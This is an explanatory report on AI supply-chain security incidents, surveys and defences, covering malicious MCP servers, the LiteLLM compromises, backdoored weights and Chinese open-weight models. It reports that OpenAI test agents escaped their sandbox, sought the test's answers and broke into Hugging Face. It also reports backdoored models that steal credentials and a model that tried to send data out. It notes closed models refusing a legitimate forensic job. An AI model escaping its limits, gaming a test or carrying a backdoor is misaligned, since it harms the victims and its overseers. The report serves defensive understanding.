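These studies give almost no evidence of how many published models have backdoors in their weights, because hub scans look for code that runs and internet scans look for programs that respond, and such a backdoor involves neither. The "backdoor" category in Insights DB refers to changes in a model's structure rather than its weights, and none of the 289 models that the October study examined most closely were in it.

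ModelShield runs models but would still miss a backdoor that activates only when the input contains a trigger. Its made-up input is very unlikely to contain the trigger. Even if it did, the model would only produce text, and the test doesn't connect the model to an agent that could act on that text, so the operating system would record nothing unusual. The coding models that Pallakonda and colleagues trained to start stealing credentials in 2026 could therefore pass ModelShield's test.

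To estimate how common these backdoors are, researchers would need a detector with far fewer false alarms than Tanveer's scanner, which flagged every clean model in its test. On a hub with two million models, a detector that wrongly flagged 1% would produce about 20,000 false alarms, and nobody has a quick way to check them by hand.

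## What has happened in real incidents

Attackers have stolen emails through an MCP server and credentials through software packages that AI developers use. They have also put malware on Hugging Face, and in July 2026 AI agents broke into the site itself. Security companies discovered several of these attacks and supplied many of the figures. Other people can usually check a company's claims about a harmful file by reading the code. Its estimates of how many people an attack harmed are much harder to check, and the company has a reason to make them large because it sells protection against the same threat.

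### The MCP server that copied emails

In September 2025, the security company Koi found that postmark-mcp, an MCP server on npm, was sending copies of its users' emails to a stranger. The server let an AI agent send email through Postmark, a commercial mail service. Koi calls it the first malicious MCP server found in real use.

Postmark had published a genuine server on GitHub but not on npm, so the name was free there. Someone copied the code, published it on npm under the same name and released 15 versions that worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line that blind-copied every email to the attacker's address.

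The server added this address after it received the tool call, so a user who read every call before approving it would have seen only the intended recipient. Even a model that ignored every planted instruction would have sent the email.

Koi's software flagged the change in the new version, and its researchers read the code. They contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. Copies that people had already installed kept sending emails to the attacker.

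Two other sources support Koi's account of the theft itself. Postmark confirmed that the package was an imitation and that it secretly copied emails. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of software flaws, gives the same account and lists Google's open-source security team as its source.

The number of victims is much less certain. Koi's estimate, which it presents as a guess, is that about 300 organizations were using the package and that the attacker was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. Koi started from 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and treated each of those as a separate organization sending 10 to 50 emails a day. Paubox, which sells secure email, puts total downloads at 1,643. Both download figures could be right if nearly all the downloads came within one week. The total may also include downloads by automated copying services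 and by people who only ever had a harmless version.

The example company similarly uses an email server from npm that a volunteer wrote. If the company had pinned version 1.0.15 of a package like this one, it would not have received the harmful line of code.

### LiteLLM in March 2026

LiteLLM, the gateway that passes requests to several model providers, was compromised twice in 2026. On 24 March, attackers uploaded two harmful versions directly to PyPI, bypassing the project's normal release process. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the attack to Trivy, a security scanner the project relied on.

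The malware searched each machine for cloud credentials, database passwords, login keys and cryptocurrency wallets, and sent what it found to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. If the machine was part of a cluster, the malware also tried to spread to the cluster's other machines. NHS Digital (2026), which alerts the English health service to computer threats, reported that the code ran whenever Python started, even if nobody used LiteLLM.

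An MCP plugin played a part in the discovery of the LiteLLM attack. FutureSearch's *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) is a first-hand account from the company that first reported the attack to PyPI. The plugin, which ran inside the code editor Cursor, needed LiteLLM, so the installer fetched the new version, which contained the malware. An engineer noticed the problem because a bug in the malware made it start copies of itself until the machine crashed. Without that bug, the installer would still have fetched the malware, and FutureSearch might not have noticed. The company reports minimal damage and no leak of user data.

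Accounts disagree about how long the harmful versions of LiteLLM were available. Dholakia and Jaff, who run LiteLLM, say in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that they were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them. According to NHS Digital, PyPI blocked them at 13:38 UTC, three hours after the first upload. The difference matters because automated systems install popular packages all day.

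Ofonagoro's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (August 2026) reported that the attack may have exposed credentials from more than 2,500 organizations. OECD's *LiteLLM AI Supply Chain Attack Exposes 2,500+ Organizations Worldwide* (2026), an AI-generated summary in a monitor of AI incidents, also lists 434,000 software pipelines, the automated systems that build and test code. These figures describe exposure and don't establish how many organizations lost a credential that the attackers then used.

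### LiteLLM in October 2026

After the March attack, LiteLLM rebuilt its release system with isolated environments and stronger checks, but seven months later that system published malware. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) is the company's account of how it happened.

1. On 27 May, someone at the company accidentally published a settings file that contained the master key to an internal platform for running coding agents. The company removed the file and noted that it had to cancel the key, but it never did.
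2. On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the platform and took a GitHub token from it. The token belonged to the owner of the company's whole GitHub organization.
3. The attacker used that access to collect more credentials, including the tokens of two engineers.
4. The attacker tried to redirect the release system to a malicious repository but couldn't get the change approved, so the attacker switched off the protections with the owner's token.
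5. On 21 October, the attacker requested a release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The last step normally required approval from an account tied to a physical device in the company's office. LiteLLM had relaxed that rule the same week to publish fixes faster. Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule anyway.

LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own system built, signed and published the harmful version. A customer who checked the signature would have found it valid, because a signature shows which key signed the file, not who controlled the key at the time.

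The compromised LiteLLM package stayed on PyPI for an hour and 43 minutes. The Docker images stayed available for almost an hour longer, while staff woke the people who had access to them. *LiteLLM PyPI Package and Docker Images Compromised* (2026), by the package-scanning company Socket, lists cloud credentials, developers' passwords and keys for AI providers among the malware's targets.

*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Wiz also saw the attacker testing stolen Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the upload, to see which AI models the accounts could use. Criminals use such access to run AI services at the victim's expense. The tests are good evidence that the attacker obtained working credentials, though this evidence comes only from Wiz.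 When Martin's article appeared on 26 October, no affected organization had publicly confirmed a breach. By then, Australian police had charged two men over alleged membership of the group linked to the March attack, but nobody had identified the October attacker.

### Packages with MCP in their names

In June 2026, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) appeared in packages on PyPI. SecuriTricks' *Miasma Worm Campaign Spreads with New PyPI Wave* (2026) reported 37 malicious files across 19 packages, including established tools for bioinformatics. The attackers used stolen publishing tokens to hijack real packages. They uploaded harmful versions of six bioinformatics packages in under a minute, according to Endor Labs' *Shai-Hulud "Hades" Wave Hits Six PyPI Bioinformatics Packages via Stolen Tokens* (2026).

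Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* then identified 23 more package versions, some with AI and MCP themes. Corgea (2026) lists names such as "openai-mcp" and "langchain-core-mcp", which a developer could easily mistake for connectors to well-known products. Corgea thinks the change of theme made the worm more dangerous. A scientific package may stay on a research machine, but people who install MCP tools often have GitHub tokens and cloud keys on the same computer.

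The worm searched for those credentials and for AI tool tokens. VPNCentral's *New Shai-Hulud Wave Hits PyPI Packages Used by MCP and Bioinformatics Developers* (2026), which draws on Socket's work, also lists the settings of AI developer tools among the worm's targets. On the example company's laptops, those settings contain the tokens for the code repository and the mailbox.

All of these details come from security companies or summaries of their reports. Socket counted 473 package versions that the attackers published across npm and PyPI in the wider campaign, but that count doesn't show how many machines they infected.

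An npm attack from early 2026 made more direct use of MCP. SC Media's *SANDWORM_MODE*, also based on Socket's research, describes 19 packages with names that imitated real ones. The packages stole publishing tokens and cryptocurrency keys immediately, then started a second stage two to four days later. The malware also looked for keys to AI models and installed a malicious MCP server on the victim's machine. A developer who removed the package but didn't check the list of MCP servers could have left the malicious server in place.

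Attackers also used packages unrelated to MCP to reach AI developers. In May, attackers in a related campaign published malicious versions of more than 170 npm packages and of the official Python package of the AI company Mistral. LiteLLM reported that it was unaffected and that the Mistral malware ran only when a program loaded the package. In June, Microsoft (2026) reported a compromise of Mastra, a framework for building AI agents. The attackers published altered npm packages that installed a fake version of a common date library. They did not change Mastra's public source code, so a customer who reviewed it on GitHub would have found nothing wrong.

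### Asana's MCP server

Asana, which makes project-management software, released an MCP server on 1 May 2025 so that customers could connect AI applications to their projects. The server had a bug that could expose one company's data to users at another, with no attacker involved.

Asana found the bug on 4 June, took the server offline and fixed the code. The bug had probably been there since the server's release about five weeks earlier, according to a timeline from the security company UpGuard. Asana notified customers on 16 June. Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025) lists task and project details, comments and uploaded files among the data other users might have seen.

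Asana estimated that the incident affected about 1,000 customers. That figure probably includes many whose data no outsider saw, because Asana notified every company with at least one user of the MCP server. It offered to tell companies which of their users were potentially affected.

The leak exposed only data that a user's permissions allowed the MCP server to reach. A customer who connected an account with access to everything therefore risked exposing more than one who connected a restricted account. But customers could not have prevented the leak by choosing a better model or reading tool calls, because the mistake was Asana's.

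### A fake OpenAI model on Hugging Face

On 7 May 2026, HiddenLayer, an AI security company, found malware in a Hugging Face repository that imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attackers copied the real model's description almost word for word. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the harmful part was a script for loading the model. On Windows machines, the script downloaded a program that stole information. *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Delivers Malware, Gains 244K Downloads in Hours* (Hashim, 2026) lists passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets among the program's targets.

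The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious Hugging Face Repository Typosquats OpenAI* quotes HiddenLayer's view that these numbers "were almost certainly artificially inflated". Downloading the files also would not have been enough to infect a machine, because the user had to run the script. The download count is therefore not a useful estimate of the number of victims, but the repository's apparent popularity may have helped the attackers find some, since people tend to trust popular projects.

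Hugging Face removed the repository. Hashim reports that researchers linked it to six others and to an npm package. The attackers evidently used whichever site would distribute their files.

Other attacks have targeted the accounts and passwords that people keep on Hugging Face. In 2024, the company detected unauthorized access to Spaces, where users host web applications. Dataconomy (2024) reports that the company suspected intruders had reached some of the passwords and keys stored there. Hugging Face cancelled the affected tokens and told users to replace theirs.

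### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's internal systems. OpenAI (2026) says the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both set to refuse fewer requests than usual, and were taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym. They were supposed to have no direct internet access, but they found a previously unknown flaw in a program that supplied software packages to the test environment and used it to reach the internet. They then looked for the test's answers at Hugging Face.

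Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the agents got in through a malicious dataset. The site processes the datasets people upload, and this one caused a processing machine to run the agents' code. The agents then collected credentials and moved into several internal systems. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, they had access from 11 July to 13 July.

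Hugging Face noticed the intrusion through its own monitoring, which uses a language model to sort security alerts. OpenAI also noticed unusual activity, but took several days to connect it to the intrusion. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the newly disclosed attack had affected OpenAI. OpenAI realised on 20 July that its own agents were responsible, when it asked for help cancelling some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them.

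Hugging Face later reported that the agents had accessed the content of five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*). They also read technical records of searches. OpenAI found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other companies' services.

The agents do not appear to have altered any model files. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it had verified its own published software as clean, but for public models it reported only that it had found no evidence of tampering. In a later account, it stated outright that the intrusion affected no other customer-facing models. Both accounts come from Hugging Face, which knows its systems best but has a reputation to protect. Anyone who saved a copy or a checksum of a model before 11 July can check that model independently.

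The result doesn't rule out that the agents could have altered a model. They had reached the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code, and an intruder with a different aim might have used that access to change what companies download. Hugging Face advised its users to replace their access tokens as a precaution. The example company keeps one of these tokens on its inference server.

### Why Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

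Hugging Face had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions to find out what the agents had done. It first tried closed models, but they blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies these models as Claude Opus and Fable, though Hugging Face's disclosure doesn't name them.

Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It advises others to choose and test such a model before they need one.

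Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on closed models. A provider can make exceptions for users it has vetted, as OpenAI did for Hugging Face's security team after the incident, but applying for one during an attack takes time. When Hugging Face wrote its disclosure, it did not yet know whether the attacker had used an open-weight or a closed model, but the models turned out to be OpenAI's.

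### Would the same attacks have worked against ordinary software?

An incident can involve MCP or a model without revealing a weakness in either. One test is whether the same attack would have worked if the victim had been using ordinary software.

| Incident | Would it have worked against ordinary software? | What MCP or AI changed |
|---|---|---|
| postmark-mcp | Yes, any email library can add a hidden recipient | People installed a stranger's code so that an agent could use their mail |
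| LiteLLM, March | Yes | An MCP plugin brought the package onto at least one machine |
| LiteLLM, October | Yes | A platform for coding agents held the owner's token |
| June worm | Yes, the same campaign used bioinformatics packages | MCP names served as bait, and AI tools' settings were among the targets |
| SANDWORM_MODE | The theft would, but the planted server needs an application that uses MCP | Attackers had another place to leave harmful code |
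| Mistral and Mastra packages | Yes | The packages led to people who build AI systems |
| Asana | Yes, any service that stores several customers' data can mix them up | Asana opened a new route to data it already held |
| Fake Privacy Filter | Yes, fake programs are common on download sites | Users may expect to run a script before using a model |
| Hugging Face, July | Yes, a human intruder could have used the same flaws | AI agents carried out the attack |

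The planted server in SANDWORM_MODE is the only case in the table that depended on MCP itself, and the only one where tool poisoning could have played a part. Most laboratory tests of MCP measure whether planted text can mislead a model, but the attackers in the other cases did not need to do this.

Prompt injection may harm companies more often than is publicly reported. Security firms constantly monitor npm and PyPI, so they have a good chance of finding a malicious package. But if a customer's ticket misled the example company's coding agent, the evidence would be in the company's own logs, if it kept any. Outsiders would not see those logs, and the company might mistake the incident for a programmer's error.

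AI made a larger difference to what the attackers could get. A stolen cloud key now also gives access to expensive AI models, and the October attacker began testing for that within hours. Agents may also have more permissions than they need. LiteLLM's coding agents only needed to propose code changes, but their platform held a token that could control every repository the company owned. An ordinary build system with the same token would have been just as dangerous. A separate account with narrow permissions, the usual remedy, would have helped in either case.

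The Hugging Face intrusion is unusual because AI agents carried it out. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, Bloomberg reported that the agents needed hours for work that would take a skilled person weeks. That speed could make old weaknesses in any company's software more dangerous, even if the company uses neither MCP nor open-weight models. Hugging Face was exposed partly because hubs, like photo and video sites, have to process files from strangers.

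### Harm from backdoored weights

None of these incidents involved a backdoor in a model's weights. Even the fake Privacy Filter relied on a script, which HiddenLayer's researchers could read. This is only weak evidence that backdoored weights have never harmed a company, because such a case would be much harder to recognise.

Investigators found the other attacks through signs that a backdoor in a model's weights might not leave. Koi traced one attack to a single line of code in postmark-mcp, and FutureSearch discovered another after a machine crashed.

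The harm could also be mistaken for something else. If a ticket containing the trigger made the example company's agent leak a token, an investigator who read the ticket might reasonably blame prompt injection. A flaw that the model planted in a program would look like an ordinary mistake by a model or a programmer.

To confirm a backdoor, the company would need the exact model file, the text the model had received and a record of its tool calls. With all three, it could make the same comparison researchers make in the laboratory, but many companies would lack at least one. A company that runs its own model can't ask a provider for the missing logs, and if it replaced the model after the theft, it may have deleted the best evidence.

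A company that found a backdoor might not announce it. The compromised October release of LiteLLM was downloaded about 49,000 times, but within five days no company had publicly confirmed a breach, even though the affected version was publicly known. A company using a backdoored model would have no similar public warning to prompt a search.

Another possibility is that attackers rarely use backdoored weights. A harmful script works as soon as someone runs it, while a backdoor in the weights works only when its trigger appears and the agent has useful permissions. Most attackers have little reason to train a model as long as stolen tokens and fake packages work this well.

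## What surveys and government inquiries say about company use

Scans and incident reports don't show how many companies use agents, MCP servers or open-weight models, so surveys try to find out by asking managers. Cisco (2026) reports that 83% of the organizations it surveyed had planned to use AI agents, but only 29% felt truly ready to do so securely. These figures describe plans and confidence rather than the number of agents in use. Cisco sells products for securing AI, and its *Unpacking the State of AI Security in 2026* (2026) uses the same two figures to advertise a webinar.

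### Who answered Cisco's questions

Cisco's announcement doesn't name the survey behind the figures, but the 83% probably comes from the AI Readiness Index that Cisco (2025) released in October, which contains the same number. Its respondents were 8,000 senior IT and business leaders responsible for AI strategy, at organizations with more than 500 employees in 30 markets. Cisco's *AI Readiness Index Methodology* says an outside research company ran the survey double-blind, meaning that respondents didn't know Cisco had commissioned it and Cisco doesn't know who took part. People therefore had little reason to give answers that would please Cisco. But the survey left out small firms, and a company that has put someone in charge of AI strategy is more likely than most to be planning for agents.

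The source of the 29% readiness figure is less clear. In the Index, 31% of respondents said they were fully equipped to control and secure AI agents. The 29% in the Index is the share of organizations that integrate AI into their security and identity systems, so the readiness figure may come from another question or another survey.

Even if the same organizations answered both questions, the figures only show that between 14% and 35% of those planning to use agents felt ready. The 83% with plans and the 29% who felt ready add up to 112%, so at least 12% of all organizations must be in both groups, and at most 29% can be.

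Some of the other companies may not have needed to be ready yet. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI threat research, says in Help Net Security's *Enterprises are racing to secure agentic AI deployments* that a company in the early stages of adopting language models doesn't need tools that trace what agents do.

In another survey by Cisco, 19% of 650 executives in six countries worked at organizations that already used agents in production. All 650 had a stake in their organization's plans for agents, so the share among companies in general was probably lower.

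The announcements of the Readiness Index and the 2026 security report don't include figures on how many companies use MCP servers or open-weight models, keep an inventory of them, or review them before use. A manager's answers to such questions could be wrong, because programmers and their coding agents can install MCP servers without the manager's knowledge. Cisco's *Splunk Report* (2026) covers 650 chief information security officers, nearly all of whom said they were responsible for AI governance. They can describe their company's policy, but they may not know what is installed on each laptop. Survey results would be more reliable if researchers asked for the inventory itself and compared it with a sample of the company's machines.

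### The House report on Chinese models

Congressional investigators obtained companies' own documents, which surveys rarely have. In November 2026, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, the Republican chairs of two US House committees, published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the seven-month inquiry drew on documents and briefings from three companies, classified briefings, and private meetings with agencies, industry and researchers. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) summarises what the companies disclosed.

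| Company | Chinese models it uses | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Airbnb | Customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen, on servers in the US | An assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and summaries of about 250,000 support cases and calls a day |
| DoorDash | 25 model families | At least $5,000 in computing and operating costs for each family |
| Anysphere, maker of the Cursor code editor | A base model from Moonshot AI | The foundation of Composer 2, Anysphere's flagship model |

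Anysphere sold Composer 2 under its own name, and the public learned that it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified that model. Even a Cursor customer that kept a careful inventory could therefore have listed Composer 2 without knowing that the underlying model was Chinese.

In *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), Mark Montgomery, a cybersecurity expert at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always ignore security to lower initial costs. The examples only partly support this. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), DoorDash said it had authorized the 25 model families, which suggests that someone at the company approved them but doesn't show how carefully.

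### The security argument

The chairmen's argument has four premises: American companies use Chinese models widely, weights can contain behaviour that tests miss, the Chinese government could pressure a developer, and removing the models later would be slow and costly.

There is good evidence that Chinese models are widely used, but not of how many companies use them. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' figure that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the leading open-model repository over the past year, but one company can account for many downloads, as with MCP packages. The committees chose to investigate companies that use Chinese models, and they describe the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". Spending figures don't help much either, because neither Airbnb nor DoorDash paid a Chinese developer anything.

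Laboratory experiments support the second premise. Pallakonda and colleagues, for example, planted backdoors in coding models based on Alibaba's Qwen3. The altered models stole credentials once the trigger date arrived, yet safety benchmarks didn't expose them. The experiment shows that anyone with a copy of the weights can plant such a backdoor. It is not evidence against Alibaba.

Other tests have found suspicious behaviour in Chinese models as released. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organization than for a Chinese one. For a US defence contractor, the code was 19% more likely to be hackable. The chairmen also cite researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. An ordinary coding test might not include such prompts,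 so a company could easily miss the problem. But a model can learn these associations from its training data without anyone intending it. Running American models on the same prompts would help show whether the problem is specific to Chinese ones.

On the third premise, the chairmen have evidence of close ties between developers and the state. State investment funds and state-owned shareholders support leading Chinese developers, and the government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The Chinese military has also sought models from several of these developers in its tenders, but a military can buy a model without having influenced its design.

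The chairmen also cite NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accuse six Chinese developers of distillation, here meaning training their models on American models' answers without permission, and say the Chinese government was probably aware of it. Copying a competitor's model is very different from planting a backdoor in one's own. The ties make government pressure plausible but don't show that Beijing has ordered anyone to tamper with a model. The report also has a classified annex, which may contain stronger evidence.

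Nobody in China can change the copy of a model a company already has, so pressure on a developer would affect only future releases. A company would be exposed again each time it installed a new version. The US think tank CNAS (2026) argues that wide adoption spreads security vulnerabilities and gives the Chinese Communist Party leverage even if Beijing does nothing.

Evidence is mixed on whether the models are slow and costly to remove. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could replace the models in most of its other uses almost immediately. The chairmen compare the models to telecommunications equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Phone companies had to buy and install new hardware, whereas a company that replaces a model mainly has to repeat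 its customization and testing. The comparison is more convincing when it comes to finding the models, which is hard because other companies can rename them and build them into their products.

The chairmen also cite evidence about attackers who use Chinese models. One estimate is that $4,400 was enough to cut the refusal rate of a powerful model made by Zhipu from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is a serious danger to the public, but attackers could still download the model even if every American company stopped using it.

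### Replies to the argument

A company can run downloaded weights without any contact with their developer. According to IANS, the committees accept that a company running the models on American servers is much less likely to send its users' data directly to China.

International Business Times UK's *Alibaba AI Model Secretly Tried To Send Data To Beijing Server* (2026) reports that, according to Cohere, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next tried to send a test file to a server in Beijing during a sandboxed test. Software around the model would have had to carry out the request, so a company could prevent such a transfer by blocking connections to unknown addresses. Cohere sells competing models and benefits from distrust of Qwen, so someone independent should repeat the test, preferably with American models as well.

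A model's country of origin is also weak evidence of whether a particular copy is safe. Luong (2026) reports in *Two Loops* that Hugging Face had more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen in March. The people who made them could live anywhere, and any of them could have added a backdoor. A ban based on the original developer's nationality would exclude an unaltered Chinese model but permit an American one that someone had maliciously altered and repackaged.

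Avoiding Chinese models can also leave a company dependent on a few closed providers. The chairmen acknowledged this concern in a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026). American open-weight models are an alternative, but the best one came tenth in the ranking the committees used, behind six Chinese models. A Chinese model a company has already downloaded stays available but will gradually become outdated. The chairmen also report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models.

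These replies don't remove the risk of a backdoor, but they weaken the case for treating a developer's nationality as the main test of safety. Most companies have more reason to worry about an unfamiliar group that repackages models than about Alibaba. Extra caution about Chinese developers makes more sense for defence contractors and power companies, because a government would have a stronger motive to sabotage them.

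### What the chairmen recommend

The report's 12 recommendations include building competitive American open-weight models and evaluating Chinese ones systematically. The chairmen also recommend banning Chinese models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and from high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. A ban limited to these uses fits the evidence better than a ban for all companies.

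They also propose a provenance standard and an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Cursor's customers could have learned about the Moonshot model from such a list. It would be useful wherever a model was made, as long as sellers fill it in honestly and name everyone who altered the model.

These are only proposals. According to CNBC, quoted by Slashdot, some government departments have banned Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, but American companies may use them. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a separate bill that would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

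### The July 2026 letter

Four months before the House report, NVIDIA and Microsoft led an industry letter defending open-weight models. Shepard (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi* that the letter appeared a week after Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model the company said rivalled the best American ones. Officials in Washington had responded to the release by raising the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. The letter mentioned neither China nor Moonshot. The companies argued that open weights make advanced AI "more accessible, adaptable and widely available", and that American leadership depends on a strong open ecosystem.

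Like NVIDIA and Microsoft, signatories Meta and Palantir have a financial interest in that outcome because they build products with AI. Google and OpenAI, which joined later, have less obvious reasons, but both publish some open models alongside their closed ones. The letter is consistent with the House report on the main point, because the chairmen also want more American open-weight models.

Anthropic didn't sign the letter. Axios calls the company the industry's clearest public sceptic of the most capable open-weight models. It reports chief executive Dario Amodei's argument that these models become harder to control once released, because nobody can revoke or update the weights. Amodei was stating his general position, not replying directly to the letter. Anthropic also has a financial interest, because cheap open models compete with the closed models it sells.

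The following Monday, NVIDIA launched the Open Secure AI Alliance, a group of more than 25 companies that calls for open models to be treated as "defensive assets, not liabilities". NVIDIA accepted that people can misuse open models but said the risks aren't unique to them. The July attack on Hugging Face was a poor test of Amodei's argument, although Axios describes it as one, because the attack came from OpenAI's models while OpenAI still controlled the weights. The attack supports NVIDIA's point that closed models can be dangerous too, but it isn't evidence against Amodei's point that a developer can withdraw a closed model and can't withdraw one that people have already downloaded.

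### What self-reports can show

Surveys can give a reasonable picture of what managers plan and where they feel unprepared. In the 2025 Cybersecurity Readiness Index (Cisco, 2025), 45% of respondents felt their organization had the staff and expertise for a comprehensive AI security assessment. Managers have little reason to invent a weakness, so the less confident answers are fairly credible. The confident answers are weaker evidence, because a manager can feel prepared without having tested the company's defences.

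In the same survey, 86% said their organization had experienced an AI-related security incident in the past year. One manager might count an employee pasting a customer list into a chatbot, while another might count only stolen credentials, so the figure doesn't measure how many organizations attackers had compromised.

Managers can also report only incidents they know about. A company that used postmark-mcp before Koi exposed it could honestly have reported no incidents while the server copied its emails to a stranger. Companies with good monitoring may therefore report more incidents than companies that keep no logs, even if attackers have compromised fewer of their systems.

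## Which defences have been tested and which are only recommended

Pinning an MCP server to one version doesn't necessarily stop the code it runs from changing. James Lagermann of the network security company Corelight noticed this on an administrator's workstation in the company's lab. Zorz (2026), in *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think*, reports that a server pinned to one release ran with 15 different sets of dependencies (the libraries a program needs) in five weeks, although nobody had changed its configuration. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the encryption library and the MCP development kit.

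A pin usually fixes only the version of the server's own package. That package depends on libraries, often without specifying exact versions, and those libraries depend on others. The developers of one server on the workstation had published a lock file, which lists the exact version of every library and a hash (a short fingerprint) of its contents. But the workstation started its servers with uvx, a Python counterpart of npx, which ignored the lock file and chose library versions again from PyPI whenever it rebuilt the server. Although most starts reused a stored copy, the workstation had accumulated 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

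The problem probably extends well beyond this workstation. Corelight reviewed 35 MCP servers from its lab and two vendors' catalogues. For 23 of them, the recommended installation fetched libraries from a public site every time the server was started, installed or built.

### The chance of catching a hijacked release

Suppose a machine rebuilds a server every 48 hours, and a hijacked version of one of the server's libraries stays on PyPI for three hours. The machine installs the hijacked version only if it rebuilds the server during those three hours, so the chance is 3/48, or about 6%.

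Each such machine has a 93.75% chance of missing the release. If a company has 100 of them and they rebuild at independent times, the chance that all 100 miss it is 0.9375^100, or about 0.2%. The chance that at least one installs the malware is therefore more than 99%, and one may be enough for the attacker if it holds an administrator's credentials.

Real machines may not be independent. If all 100 rebuilt at the same moment, the company's chance of an infection would fall back to about 6%, but an infection would affect all 100 machines instead of about six.

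### Freezing the code and keeping it current

Corelight then froze five servers. It pinned each to an exact state of its source code, installed it once from a lock file with hashes, turned off update checks and started the installed copy directly. Over the next two weeks the five servers started 457 times, and their packages still matched the lists from installation day. No attack took place during the test, so it did not show whether freezing prevents theft.

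Freezing the installed code keeps out malicious changes if an attacker later hijacks a library. It doesn't help if the code was already malicious when the company installed it, and it doesn't work for remote servers.

Frozen code also becomes outdated, so someone has to keep checking it for known flaws. When Corelight froze one server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions uvx would have fetched that day, and some of those packages mattered for security. Lagermann's own servers are checked every night, and any affected server is updated the next morning.

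The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises William Woodruff's argument that security companies catch most malicious packages within about a week, so waiting one to two weeks before installing updates would avoid 80–90% of these attacks. A two-week delay would have kept out the harmful version of postmark-mcp, which Koi exposed in the month of its release. Waiting only helps if someone else finds the attack first, and it also delays fixes. A company could delay ordinary updates but quickly install fixes for known flaws that affect it.

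### Narrow and short-lived tokens

Restricting a token to one repository limits what a misled agent can reach, and making it expire limits how long a thief can use it. The attacker who entered LiteLLM's systems in October used a key the company had accidentally published more than four months earlier, so a 30-day key would have expired by then. Expiry gives much less protection once an attacker is inside. The LiteLLM attacker was testing stolen cloud credentials within hours.

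Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend that each user log in separately instead of sharing one company token. The logs then show who did what, and the company can cancel one person's access without interrupting everyone else's. They also recommend that servers offer different tools to different roles. The official GitHub server has more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and most AI applications give users no easy way to switch off tools they don't need.

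Laboratory tests suggest that permissions alone do little against tool poisoning. In *Semantic Attacks on Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2025) tested three models in a simulated office with six tools. Checking permissions reduced unsafe tool calls from 36% to 31%. The small effect makes sense because the attacks misused tools that the agent had permission to use. The test doesn't measure how much harm an access token with narrower permissions would have prevented.

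Another way to protect tokens is to keep them out of settings files, where the June worm looked for them. ReversingLabs, a security company, describes a tool by Astrix Security that fetches a server's token from a protected store when the server starts. A malicious server would still receive its own token, but another program couldn't read that token from the settings files.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits which files, network addresses and other programs a server can reach. Errico and colleagues propose running every MCP server in a container or virtual machine whose files are read-only by default. The server would receive none of the host machine's credentials and could connect only to approved addresses. Limits on memory and processing time would stop a faulty server from using up the machine's resources.

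At the example company, a sandbox would stop the volunteer's email server from opening the settings file that holds the repository token. It would not protect the mailbox, because the server needs mailbox access to work. A sandboxed copy of postmark-mcp could still have added its hidden recipient to every message.

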